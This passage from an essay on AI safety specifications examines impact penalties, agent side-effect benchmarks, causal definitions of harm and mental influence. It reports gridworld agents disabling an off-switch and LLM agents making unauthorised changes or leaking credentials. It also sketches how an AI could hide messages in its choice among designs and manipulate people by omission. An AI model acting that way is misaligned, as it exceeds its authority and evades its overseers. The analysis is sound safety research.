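| Through the vase | 2 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Around the vase | 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

In the last column, the detour has the higher penalty because it includes more moves that change how soon the robot could reach B. Raising $\lambda$ would strengthen the robot's incentive to take the route through the vase. A designer who picks auxiliary rewards by hand and forgets the vase can therefore make things worse, even though the penalty was supposed to protect against such omissions.

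Turner and colleagues avoid this by drawing the auxiliary rewards at random. On this grid, a reward function that assigns a random number to each of the 11 states has a $5/11$ chance of being highest in a state where the vase is whole. The chance that five such functions are all highest in states where the vase is broken is $(6/11)^5$, or about 5%. Five random rewards would therefore nearly always include one that a patient robot could pursue less well after breaking the vase. This fits their finding that five random auxiliary rewards were enough in their experiments.

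Relative reachability doesn't require anyone to mention vases, but someone still has to choose $\beta$, which amounts to deciding how many moves a vase is worth. If each move reduces the robot's reward by 1, the detour reduces it by 2 more than the short route does. Relative reachability then saves the vase only if $\beta \times 5/11$ is more than 2, so $\beta$ has to be above 4.4.

The penalty also depends on someone's choice of what counts as a state. If the robot could turn the vase to any of ten positions from a neighbouring square, and the world model recorded the position, there would be 50 states with a whole vase and still six with a broken one. The penalty for breaking the vase would rise from 0.45 to 0.89, although the vase would be no more valuable to anyone. If the world model left out the vase, the penalty would be zero.

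Counting states also produces odd penalties for larger disasters. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four states, in which breaking one vase makes half of the states unreachable and breaking the second removes only another quarter. With a hundred vases that the robot can break separately, the penalty is still one half for breaking the first and just under 1 for breaking all hundred. Relative reachability does distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, as they intended, but in this case the last 99 together add less to the penalty than the first.

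### Which state of affairs to compare with

On the six-square grid, only the robot changes anything. When other things move too, the designer has to choose between at least three baselines: the starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted (inaction), and the state that would have resulted if it had skipped only its latest action (stepwise inaction). These names come from Krakovna and colleagues.

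They tested all three penalties on small gridworlds. They trained an agent for 10,000 episodes under each penalty, using 20 random seeds. They scaled the agent's score so that 1 was the behaviour they wanted and 0 was the behaviour they were trying to prevent.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the plate. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalized agents took the plate off the belt to prevent it. Both inaction baselines fixed this, because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

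In another, the belt carries a vase towards the end, where it will break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. An agent using discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It did this because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so a whole vase counted as a deviation for as long as it stayed whole. This agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. In both examples, the attempt to prevent side effects caused the bad behaviour.

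The stepwise baseline avoids this too. It penalizes the agent only once for moving the vase, at the step when the agent collects the reward. But it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing from then on, one after its latest action and one without that action, and compare them.

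"Doing nothing" still has to be defined. Their example is an agent driving a car along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if doing nothing at a water plant means leaving the pumps off, the baseline is water without chlorine, and an AI that failed to disinfect the water wouldn't be penalized. The engineers would probably compare the AI with the old controller instead. But if the old controller had been giving one neighbourhood too much chlorine, correcting that would count as a side effect. Choosing a baseline means deciding which existing state deserves protection, and the residents of that neighbourhood might choose differently from the engineers.

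The agent shouldn't put the vase back on the belt, but there are other effects that an agent should undo. Suppose the plant's AI opens a hydrant to take a sample, and people want it to close the hydrant afterwards. The inaction baseline encourages this, because closing the hydrant brings the world closer to what it would have been without the AI, but for the same reason it encourages the AI to undo a rescue. The stepwise baseline gives the AI no incentive to undo the rescue, but also none to close the hydrant, since the hydrant would stay open if the AI now did nothing. The formula has no term that distinguishes the task's intended effects from its side effects. Weld and Etzioni had a person supply that information by writing restore conditions. In the vase example, a designer could also make the reward last for as long as the vase stays whole, but only if she already knew that saving the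 vase was the goal.

### How well the penalties worked

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on five gridworlds, each with one thing the agent should not do: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. They used 30 random auxiliary rewards and set $\lambda$ to 0.67. The agent received a hidden score of 1 for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect. The full method achieved the best possible outcome in all five gridworlds. An agent with no penalty did so in two, and relative reachability with an inaction baseline did so in three.

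Small changes to the design made the agent fail. With the starting state baseline, the agent disabled the off-switch and stopped the pallet. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back. A version that learned its behaviour without a model of the gridworld also disabled the off-switch, whereas the successful version had a perfect model and planned nine steps ahead.

An agent that avoids being switched off is better able to pursue its auxiliary goals than if it had been switched off. A penalty for losses alone doesn't count this gain, so Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well. Krakovna and colleagues note that this can also discourage desirable changes. At the water plant, the AI would be penalised for mending a broken pump because the repair would give it more options. The designer has to decide whether the extra protection against an AI that gains power is worth leaving some repairs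 undone.

The weight $\lambda$ has to stay within a range, too. In these gridworlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and the agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary reward. Reaching the goal is therefore worth $1 - \lambda$, so with $\lambda$ above 1 the agent never finished its task. This is the paralysis that Dalrymple expects from a specification that is too conservative.

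Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is feasible only in gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation scales better because it needs only one value function per auxiliary reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested it in SafeLife, a set of larger puzzle worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single random auxiliary reward, their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. This is encouraging because the worlds were large and varied, but they were still made of coloured cells, and the benchmark's designers decided which patterns an agent should leave alone.

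In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues later tried rewarding the agent for remaining able to carry out tasks that people might give it next. To prevent interference like that in the sushi example, the method leaves out any future task that would have become impossible under a default policy, such as doing nothing. This comes closer to what people care about than counting states does, but a designer has to supply the possible tasks and the default policy.

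### Language-model agents

Most tests of language-model agents in 2026 have started from what the user permitted, with no general measure of impact. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a set $A$ of changes that the user has authorised, plus a small allowance for bookkeeping such as marking a message as read. If $W$ is the set of changes that the agent actually makes, its side effects are

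$$W \setminus A,$$

that is, everything in $W$ that isn't in $A$. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a technical fault. The reply is in $A$. Four of the 11 models tested also added a comment to a linked support ticket, which isn't.

The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, with rates ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Several developers have released stronger models since, so these rates may be out of date. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% had side effects, but this includes ambiguous requests, for which the test automatically counts the goal as achieved. On unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%, which is probably a fairer measure of how often an agent completes a task but also causes side effects.

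The rate depends on which changes the researchers count. When they excluded extra changes to objects the user had already authorised the agent to edit, the overall rate fell from 15.2% to 13.3%. When they counted only changes visible to outsiders, it fell to 7.6%. The ranking of the models stayed similar under both rules.

The researchers also asked three people to judge 106 possible changes without knowing how the test had classified them. Even for emails and calendars, people were too unsure or divided to produce a clear majority on 28 of the changes, about a quarter. The majority agreed with the test on 72 of the other 78, and the six disagreements were all over changes that the test had flagged but the majority thought were fine.

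Coding agents have the same problem, with less clear boundaries. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents changed code they should have left alone in up to 59% of cases on coding tasks. On system tasks, they created unrequested test files or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs. These are the worst results for any agent, and a leftover test script is usually a nuisance at most, but other side effects can do more harm. In an example from *SNARE* (2026), all four combinations of agent and model leaked production credentials during a routine data migration. Ordinary benchmarks would count such a run as a success if the task was complete.

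One way to reduce side effects is to state the boundary in the prompt. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which removing an explicit statement of the authorised scope raised the coding agent Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The benchmark's own paper, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), treats this effect as a problem for testing, arguing that a prompt which states the scope tests whether the agent can match text rather than whether it can infer the boundary. For someone who just wants a safe agent, the result is fairly encouraging, but the same paper notes that users rarely list what is off-limits.

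Another way is to make the agent ask the user first. When *Task Success Is Not Enough* told GPT-5.4 to get confirmation before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named, its rate of side effects on a harder subset of tasks fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share of goals it achieved also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. Asking moves the judgement from the specification to the user, who has to make it again for every doubtful action.

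General measures of impact still appear in recent work. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard called POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. But an emailed reply is hard to reverse, and a user who asks for one wants the agent to send it. Some evaluators put the judgement directly into the definition of an unintended outcome. The rubric in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) counts an outcome as unintended only if, among other conditions, it "violates a normal contextual or safety expectation" and isn't trivial. A person can apply that rule to a deleted file fairly easily, but a verifier can't until somebody has defined "normal" and "trivial".

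### How much the designers had to supply

A supporter of impact penalties could accept all of this and reply that these choices require far less information than a full account of what people value. The gridworld experiments allow a rough comparison. Krakovna and colleagues varied the baseline (three options), the measure of deviation (three), the discounting (two), whether gains count (two) and $\beta$ (eight values). That makes at most 288 combinations, so picking one takes about eight bits, compared with the 1,000 bits needed to label 1,000 outcomes one by one.

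Turner and colleagues support this reply better, because they used the same number of random auxiliary rewards and the same $\lambda$ in all five gridworlds. Neither setting contained any information about crates, people or vases, and the agent still avoided harming any of them. If that carried over to the real world, specifying "no harmful side effects" would be much easier than aligning an AI's values.

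There are two reasons to doubt that it would. One is that the researchers used a hidden score to find the right eight bits. Krakovna and colleagues tried all eight values of $\beta$ for each penalty and gridworld and kept the one with the best hidden score, which they describe as reflecting the designer's true preferences. They could do this because they already knew that people want to eat the sushi and keep the vase. Nobody has such a score for an AI that runs a power grid. Even in the gridworlds, choosing the wrong baseline was enough to lower the score from near 1 to 0.

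The other reason is that each gridworld contained only a few objects, because its designers had already left out everything that doesn't matter. In a kitchen, a robot also disturbs dust, warms the air and wears down the floor, all of which are practically irreversible. Random auxiliary rewards over a complete physical description would respond to those changes as readily as to a broken vase. To prevent that, designers have to list the variables that matter, and such a list contains much information about what people value.

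The work on language-model agents suggests that specifications need more information as settings become richer. The office benchmark needed an authorised set for each of its 201 tasks. Each set was short, and the researchers could generate all of them from 47 templates, so this is still far from a full account of human values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted Turner and colleagues' penalty to language-model agents, but its test on text-based games used explicit ethical information. The auxiliary scores came from five models, each assigned a named ethical concern such as harm prevention or honesty, and the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations.

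The reply therefore seems right for environments with few variables and an obvious default, such as a robot in a warehouse, where a penalty with a few parameters could plausibly prevent damage that nobody listed. It is much weaker for an AI that acts in the world at large, where it matters most how much weight each state gets. A penalty that counts every state equally treats an heirloom and a jam jar alike if the agent can break either one. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state its own weight, learned from human feedback. Developers also use human feedback to train language models to behave as people want.

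## Specifying harm and manipulation

An impact penalty counts changes to the world, so somebody still has to decide which changes matter. A more direct approach is to define harm to a person and forbid it. Two groups of researchers published mathematical definitions of harm in 2022. Both groups used causal models, sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. With such a model, one can calculate what would have happened if an AI had acted differently.

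### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from a common view in philosophy that an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Its main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, but according to the paper, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

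To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues give each patient three independent traits. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. For 100 patients this gives:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |
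| Die either way | 20 | 10 |

The third row is the harm, and it matches the paper's figures of 0 and 0.1 per patient. The general formula, for outcomes that one can list, is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\big(0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the action, $x$ the context, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the person's utility function. The default action is $\bar a$, and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have produced. The formula averages over the outcomes the default action might have produced, given what did happen, and counts only those in which the person would have been better off. In the example, $\bar a$ is no treatment and $U$ is 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies.

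Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Both treatments here gain 30 survivors per 100 ($30-0$ and $40-10$), so an agent that only maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer treatment 1. They therefore subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ sets its extra weight.

Someone has to supply the causal model, the utility function, the default action and $\lambda$, and decide whether to consider only certain causal paths. The researchers say that the practitioner must choose the default action.

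The calculated harm depends heavily on the causal model. The 10 deaths in the table depend on the assumption that robustness and allergy are independent. If every allergic patient were also robust, treatment 2 would harm 20 patients in 100, and if none were, it would harm nobody. Recovery rates in a clinical trial would be the same in all three cases. So a verifier with only the trial's results could prove that the treatment harms at most 20 patients in 100, but couldn't determine whether it harms any.

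### Why outcomes alone are not enough

The chlorine range classifies outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable regardless of what caused them. Richens and colleagues study objectives of this kind, which depend only on the context, the action and the outcome. They prove that, under mild conditions, for any such objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent pursuing the objective can choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains. "Needlessly" means that another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

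Their investment example is more persuasive. Alice has put $80 into shares and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade. If it is cautious enough to avoid a large gamble, it reduces or cancels her investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. This is also a problem for conservative specifications, since an AI can harm someone by protecting her from risks she chose to take.

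An assistant that penalises harm, measured against a default of leaving the investment alone, never cancels. But it makes the clever trade only if the harm penalty $\lambda$ is above about 12. With a smaller $\lambda$, even a value of 10 that a designer might think very careful, it multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000.

The definition seems to work well in a narrow medical setting. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. In the model, lowering the dose slightly could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. The inputs the definition needs were already available, because psychiatrists have a standard score for symptoms and a zero dose is an obvious default.

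### Comparing with a normal level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility $d$ in place of a default action. It represents how well off the person would normally be. An action $x$ that leads to outcome $o$ harms the person if both of these conditions hold:

$$\textbf{H1}:\quad u(o) < d,$$

$$\textbf{H2}:\quad \text{for some } x' \text{ and } o',\; x \text{ rather than } x' \text{ caused } o \text{ rather than } o', \text{ and } u(o) < u(o').$$

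They add a third condition for what they call strict harm:

$$\textbf{H3}:\quad u(o) \le u(o''), \text{ where } o'' \text{ is what } x' \text{ would in fact have led to.}$$

The outcomes $o'$ and $o''$ can differ because of how the definition handles causation. In one of the paper's examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees die either way, so a simple comparison shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody and ask what would have happened without the bomb. The refugees would then have lived, so the bombing harmed them. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by counting only the direct path from the action to the victim. A specification needs some provision like this, because otherwise it would allow an AI to kill anyone who was about to die.

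In a companion paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big),$$

using whichever alternative makes this largest. They apply it to the same two treatments and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0% and 10% for Richens and colleagues.

The 16% are patients who die on treatment 1 but would have lived on treatment 2. They are not robust, are resistant to treatment 1 and are not allergic to treatment 2, so their share is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The 20% are all the patients whom treatment 2 kills. Four in every 100 patients are in this second group but would have died under any of the three options, so the 20% figure presumably relies on the same account of causation as the drone example. If one instead compared each death with the best alternative,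 both treatments would harm 16%, and there would again be no reason to prefer treatment 1.

Suppose a hospital required that a treatment harm no more than 15% of patients. Both treatments would pass under one published definition of harm and fail under the other, even if everyone agreed on the medical facts. Richens and colleagues argue that people normally judge a medicine against no treatment, and that a drug isn't harmful merely because it is less effective than another. A drug regulator probably wants the comparison with no treatment. But a patient's family might reasonably prefer to compare the two drugs if the doctor had both available and could have known which one would work.

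### Failing to help

Failing to give someone a benefit is usually not harming them. Beckers and colleagues discuss a man who considers giving his friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so the default utility is that of having no clubs, and H1 fails. They also consider a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. The causal structure is the same, and the utilities could be too. But in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, it seems right to set the default at receiving one, so the customer harms the waiter there but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

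The default action works similarly. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who fails to give a patient the standard treatment with a bystander who also does nothing. The doctor's default is to give the treatment and the bystander's is not to, so only the doctor does harm. In both definitions, the default depends on a judgement about what people owe each other.

Specifying harm requires a default to compare outcomes against, and nobody has settled what that default should be for an AI. Suppose an AI at a water plant notices from a household's water use that an elderly resident has probably collapsed. Ignoring her would be a harm if the AI has a doctor's duties, but not if it counts as a bystander. If the default is the best the AI could do, every missed opportunity is a harm, and a capable AI would be causing enormous harm all the time. If the default is what would happen if the AI did nothing,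 an AI that lets the chlorine run out does no harm, which is the same problem that inaction baselines have for side effects.

Each group found a case that the other's definition of harm seems to get wrong. In Richens and colleagues' case, Alice keeps her golf clubs, which she has no duty to give Bob. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as a harm, the default utility has to be higher than the utility of being robbed. But then Alice also meets both of Beckers and colleagues' conditions, so their definition implies that she harmed Bob by keeping her own clubs.

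Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the usual medicine to a patient, who then has a very rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is to prescribe the usual medicine, the doctor took the default action, so under the formula there is no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default for this question should be "no treatment". They regard a default as a point of comparison, not an endorsement.

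That is a good answer for someone investigating one case at a time, who can change the default to suit the question. It helps less with a safety specification, because the people writing it must choose the defaults, or a rule for choosing them, before they know which cases will arise.

### Harms that people accept, and harms that spare others

Neither definition has a term for consent. Suppose a patient knows the risks and chooses treatment 2 because treatment 1 would leave her in pain. If she dies of the allergy, the formula assigns the same harm as if the doctor had never asked her. An engineer could include consent by adjusting the utility function or the default, but would have to decide how large the adjustment should be and what counts as consent from someone who is frightened or badly informed.

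Beckers and colleagues apply this approach to euthanasia. They say that disagreement about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life can be described as disagreement about the right default. This helps locate the dispute, and they present the definition's openness on such matters as a feature. However, a verifier can't check anything until someone specifies the default.

Whoever writes the model can also change the verdict on harm by leaving out an available action. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Standard procedure is to alert the driver, Bob, and give him 10 seconds to take over, which is too long. The car instead steers into a fence and injures him. Let the utilities be 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the other car. If the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing, it harmed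 Bob but didn't strictly harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If one adds that option to the model and believes him, the car strictly harmed him.

Harder problems arise when an action harms one person and spares others. Suppose contaminated water will kill the residents of five houses, one in each, unless the plant's AI diverts it to a sixth house, where it will kill one person. The default is to leave the valve alone, and each survivor adds 1 to the utility. If the engineers add up the utilities before applying the formula of Richens and colleagues, diverting the water scores 5 and the default scores 1, so the harm is 0. If they apply the formula to each person first and then add up the results, the harm is 1 and the benefit is 5. The AI then diverts the water only if $5-\lambda > 1$, or $\lambda < 4$.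 The formula doesn't determine which order is right, and people have argued about cases like this for decades.

Beckers and colleagues warn against simply adding up harms, because the total doesn't show who bears them. They compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Most people would object far more if the 1,000 all came from one poor minority than if they were chosen at random.

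Beckers and colleagues also discuss other researchers' suggestion to weight each person's probability of harm before adding them up. Suppose one policy is certain to harm one particular household, while another gives each of 1,000 households a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same harm. The expected harm is 1 in both cases. With weights, the second policy scores 2 and looks worse if people treat such small probabilities as double their true size, but it scores 0 and looks better if they ignore them. Beckers and colleagues note that people do both, depending on the case, so observing how people behave wouldn't be enough to choose the weights.

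### Harm as something that people supply

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses the default-utility definition of harm, which isn't surprising since Joseph Halpern co-wrote both papers. In the appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues state that the default utility and the utilities of outcomes are given as part of the model. They also simplify the account of causation to a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, while noting that the real definition is more complicated. Under the simplified version, taken literally, the drone didn't harm the refugees.

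They write that covering the utilities and later consequences of an event in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge". Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, though they expect practical models to have few variables. Richens and colleagues doubt this and point out that even their drug model doesn't fit the method, because the dose can take any value in a range. A causal model of everyone a general-purpose AI might affect would be far larger.

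Another approach is to leave harm undefined. In work published in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no event that somebody else has to define, and bound its probability. Mathematicians can then work on the bound before there is an agreed definition of harm. Such a bound would be very useful for the event "some tap exceeds 4.0 milligrams per litre", but for "the AI harms a resident" it would be only as good as the rule that decides which cases count, and the two published definitions already disagree about a simple medical example. A yes-or-no event also makes no distinction between a rash and a death, so somebody has to set a threshold of severity or define several events with different limits.

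One might conclude that nobody can ever specify harm completely. What counts as harmful depends on people's circumstances and attitudes, and no written text will capture all of them. This is plausible for harm in general, but it doesn't follow that every specification is unsafe. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes, 100 of which are harmful, and a conservative specification forbids 300, including all of the harmful ones. Knowing whether the specification forbids an outcome then removes only about 41% of the uncertainty about whether it is harmful:

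$$1-\frac{0.3 \times H(1/3)}{H(0.1)} \approx 1-\frac{0.275}{0.469} \approx 0.41,$$

where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$. The specification is a poor description of harm, but it permits none.

The argument from incompleteness therefore holds only if some harmful outcomes always remain among the 700 permitted ones. This seems very likely for an AI that deals with millions of people in open-ended ways. But for a pump that can only add chlorine, engineers have a decent chance of finding a range that permits no seriously harmful outcomes. To know they had succeeded, they would still need to know which outcomes are harmful, at least well enough to be sure that all of them are forbidden.

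### When the AI changes what a person wants

Both definitions assume that the person's utility function stays the same. Suppose a media company's AI can leave Ana alone, in which case she will spend her evenings reading, or persuade her that scrolling through short videos is better, in which case she will scroll. Before the persuasion she values reading at 1 and scrolling at 0, and afterwards she values them the other way round. If the default is to leave her alone, the harm depends on which values one uses:

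| Values used to judge | If left alone (reads) | If persuaded (scrolls) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's values before persuasion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana's values after persuasion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The values she would hold in each case | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under either of the lower two rows, an AI could meet any limit on harm by making people content with whatever it does. The top row protects Ana from this, but it would also count an honest argument as harmful if it persuaded a member of a violent sect to leave, because she would be worse off judged by her earlier values.

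Beckers and colleagues allow using someone else's utility function to judge harm, such as a parent's when asking whether going without ice cream harms a child. For an adult, that would mean letting somebody else decide which changes of mind are good for her. Some people would rather use the values she would hold after careful reflection. That may well be the best answer, but it requires specifying what careful reflection is and how it differs from being talked into something.

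### Being persuaded and being driven insane

The critic who doubted that a specification could be both sufficient and achievable suggested that Dalrymple test the idea on mental influence. He asked how a specification could let an AI radically change his ideas without also letting it drive him insane, and why anyone should expect to find such a specification.

This is a hard test because the two cases look similar from the outside. Both involve a large and perhaps irreversible change in one person's brain, and the AI could cause either by talking. A side-effect penalty that measured the size of the change would treat them alike. The engineers could forbid any conversation likely to leave someone with a diagnosable mental illness, which would exclude some of the worst cases. But a man could give his savings and his vote to a cause the AI invented and still pass every psychiatric test.

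The critic had seen Dalrymple mention formalised boundaries between agents as a possible approach. The idea is to protect a person by protecting the line between her and the rest of the world, without describing everything that is good or bad for her. One standard way to write such a boundary divides the world into a person's inside $V$ (her organs and thoughts), her boundary $B$ (her skin and senses) and everything outside $E$, including the AI. The boundary holds if

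$$P(V_{t+1} \mid V_t, B_t, E_t) = P(V_{t+1} \mid V_t, B_t).$$

In other words, once we know the state of her inside and her boundary, knowing about the outside world doesn't improve predictions of what happens inside her next. An AI that altered her memories directly through an implant would break this condition, unless the engineers had counted the implant as part of her boundary.

This seems a promising way to rule out some physical intrusions. The critic agreed that it was achievable but thought it clearly insufficient, because it doesn't separate the mental influences people want from the ones they don't. Speech and text reach a person through her ears and eyes, which are part of the boundary, so the equation holds equally well whether someone is teaching her well or slowly driving her mad.

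Limiting how much information crosses the boundary doesn't solve this. If a patient asks an AI whether she should stop taking her heart medicine, "yes" and "no" each carry a single bit, and one of them may kill her. Dalrymple and colleagues mention truthfulness as another property that people might want to specify, and requiring it would help with that question. But the critic noted that one can manipulate people by strategically leaving things out. An AI could persuade a town's residents to vote for untreated water without saying anything false, by telling them about every person whom chlorine has ever made ill and never mentioning cholera.

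### Talking only through narrow channels

Dalrymple didn't claim to have a specification that meets the challenge. He replied that until people have solved ambitious value alignment, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people agreed on beforehand. By "very capable" he meant AI Safety Level 4 and above in the AI company Anthropic's scheme. Dalrymple and colleagues describe those levels as generally covering human-level and superhuman intelligence.

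Dalrymple concluded that ambitious value alignment seems necessary for general-purpose chatbots at that level to be safe, so he conceded the critic's point for one of the most popular uses of AI. But he held that world-changing economic growth doesn't require giving people direct access to such systems. People could agree on specifications and safeguards for particular narrow deployments and benefit from those.

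At the water plant, this would mean that residents never talk to the AI. They might trust the town more because the water is reliably clean, and the rule allows this influence because it comes from achieving the agreed goal. The rule works less well if the goal involves changing minds. An AI whose agreed goal is to raise sales or win an election achieves it by influencing people, so the rule would permit the influence it was meant to prevent. People would need a way to recognise such goals and exclude them.

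A malicious AI could still hide messages in the irrelevant details of a verified design. Dalrymple expected to reduce this risk to an acceptable level by training the system with a GFlowNet objective, which teaches a neural network to sample solutions with probability proportional to their scores. He thought this would penalise needlessly complex designs and any bias towards particular designs among equally simple ones. For example, if 1,024 equally simple pump designs satisfy the specification, an AI could send a 10-bit message by choosing which one to output, but not if it has to pick uniformly at random.

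The critic said that stopping hidden messages would leave other ways to cause harm, and that he wanted more assurance from something called "guaranteed safe". Leaving out information, for example, can manipulate people without making the output more complex. He granted that it is probably very hard to manipulate people indirectly without adding much complexity, but he expected systems at this level to be able to do many very hard things. More generally, he doubted that reducing any simple quantity always makes an AI safer, unless one reduces it so far that the AI does nothing useful. Dalrymple said he would like to fund an experiment by the end of 2025, modelled on earlier "sleeper agent" studies, in which researchers deliberately trained models to hide harmful behaviour. The critic thought this was probably a good idea, but that it could only show that nobody had yet found a way the system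 was unsafe.

The critic is right that none of this guarantees anything about people's minds, but narrow channels make the specification much easier to write. Suppose the plant's AI can send residents only two messages, "boil your water" and "your water is safe to drink". The engineers can require it to send the first whenever a test finds dangerous bacteria and the second only after a set number of clean tests. They can check that rule against laboratory results without a theory of persuasion. The drawback is that a resident who wants to know whether she should worry about giving the water to her baby will have to ask a person.

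## Whether a safety specification is value specification in disguise

The critic who challenged Dalrymple about mental influence also doubted, more broadly, that an adequate safety specification would be significantly easier to find than a specification for ambitious value alignment. On this view, anyone who tries to write down what is safe ends up writing down what people value. He was comparing two written specifications, so his objection leaves open whether training could give an AI good values that nobody has written down.

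The objection can mean at least three things:

- A safety specification requires some value judgements.
- A safety specification requires as many value judgements as ambitious value alignment.
- If an AI optimises hard enough, leaving out one thing that people care about is as bad as getting their values wrong altogether.

It is easy to argue for the mildest of these claims and then conclude the strongest, but they need different evidence.

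### Some value judgements

Proponents accept that a specification contains value judgements. Ammann, who directs a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), writes in the programme's 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and trade-offs between competing preferences. Defining harm requires choosing whose utilities to use, and penalising side effects requires choosing a baseline to measure them against.

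There is also a philosophical reason to expect this. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) starts from David Hume's observation that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to happen. A chemist can estimate how many cancers chlorine by-products cause, but that number doesn't settle whether the town should accept them.

Safety specifications contain value judgements, but this only slightly weakens the case for them. Every speed limit contains a value judgement too, and legislators can set one without agreeing on the rest of ethics. The case for specifications depends on how many such judgements they require.

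### As many as ambitious value alignment

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculated how much a designer has to tell an AI about her preferences to make the result merely safe. In their model, the designer gives the AI a proxy for what she wants, and the AI learns how the world works and picks the plan that scores best on the proxy.

In their simplest case, each possible outcome is safe with probability $q$, independently of all the others, and the AI is able to bring about any given outcome with probability $a$. If the designer wants a safe result with probability at least $v$, the proxy has to contain at least

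$$\frac{1}{a}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

bits of information about her preferences. The part in brackets is roughly the cost of pointing to one safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes get rarer. The factor $1/a$ appears because the AI may be unable to reach the outcome that the designer points to, so she has to supply a list of alternatives.

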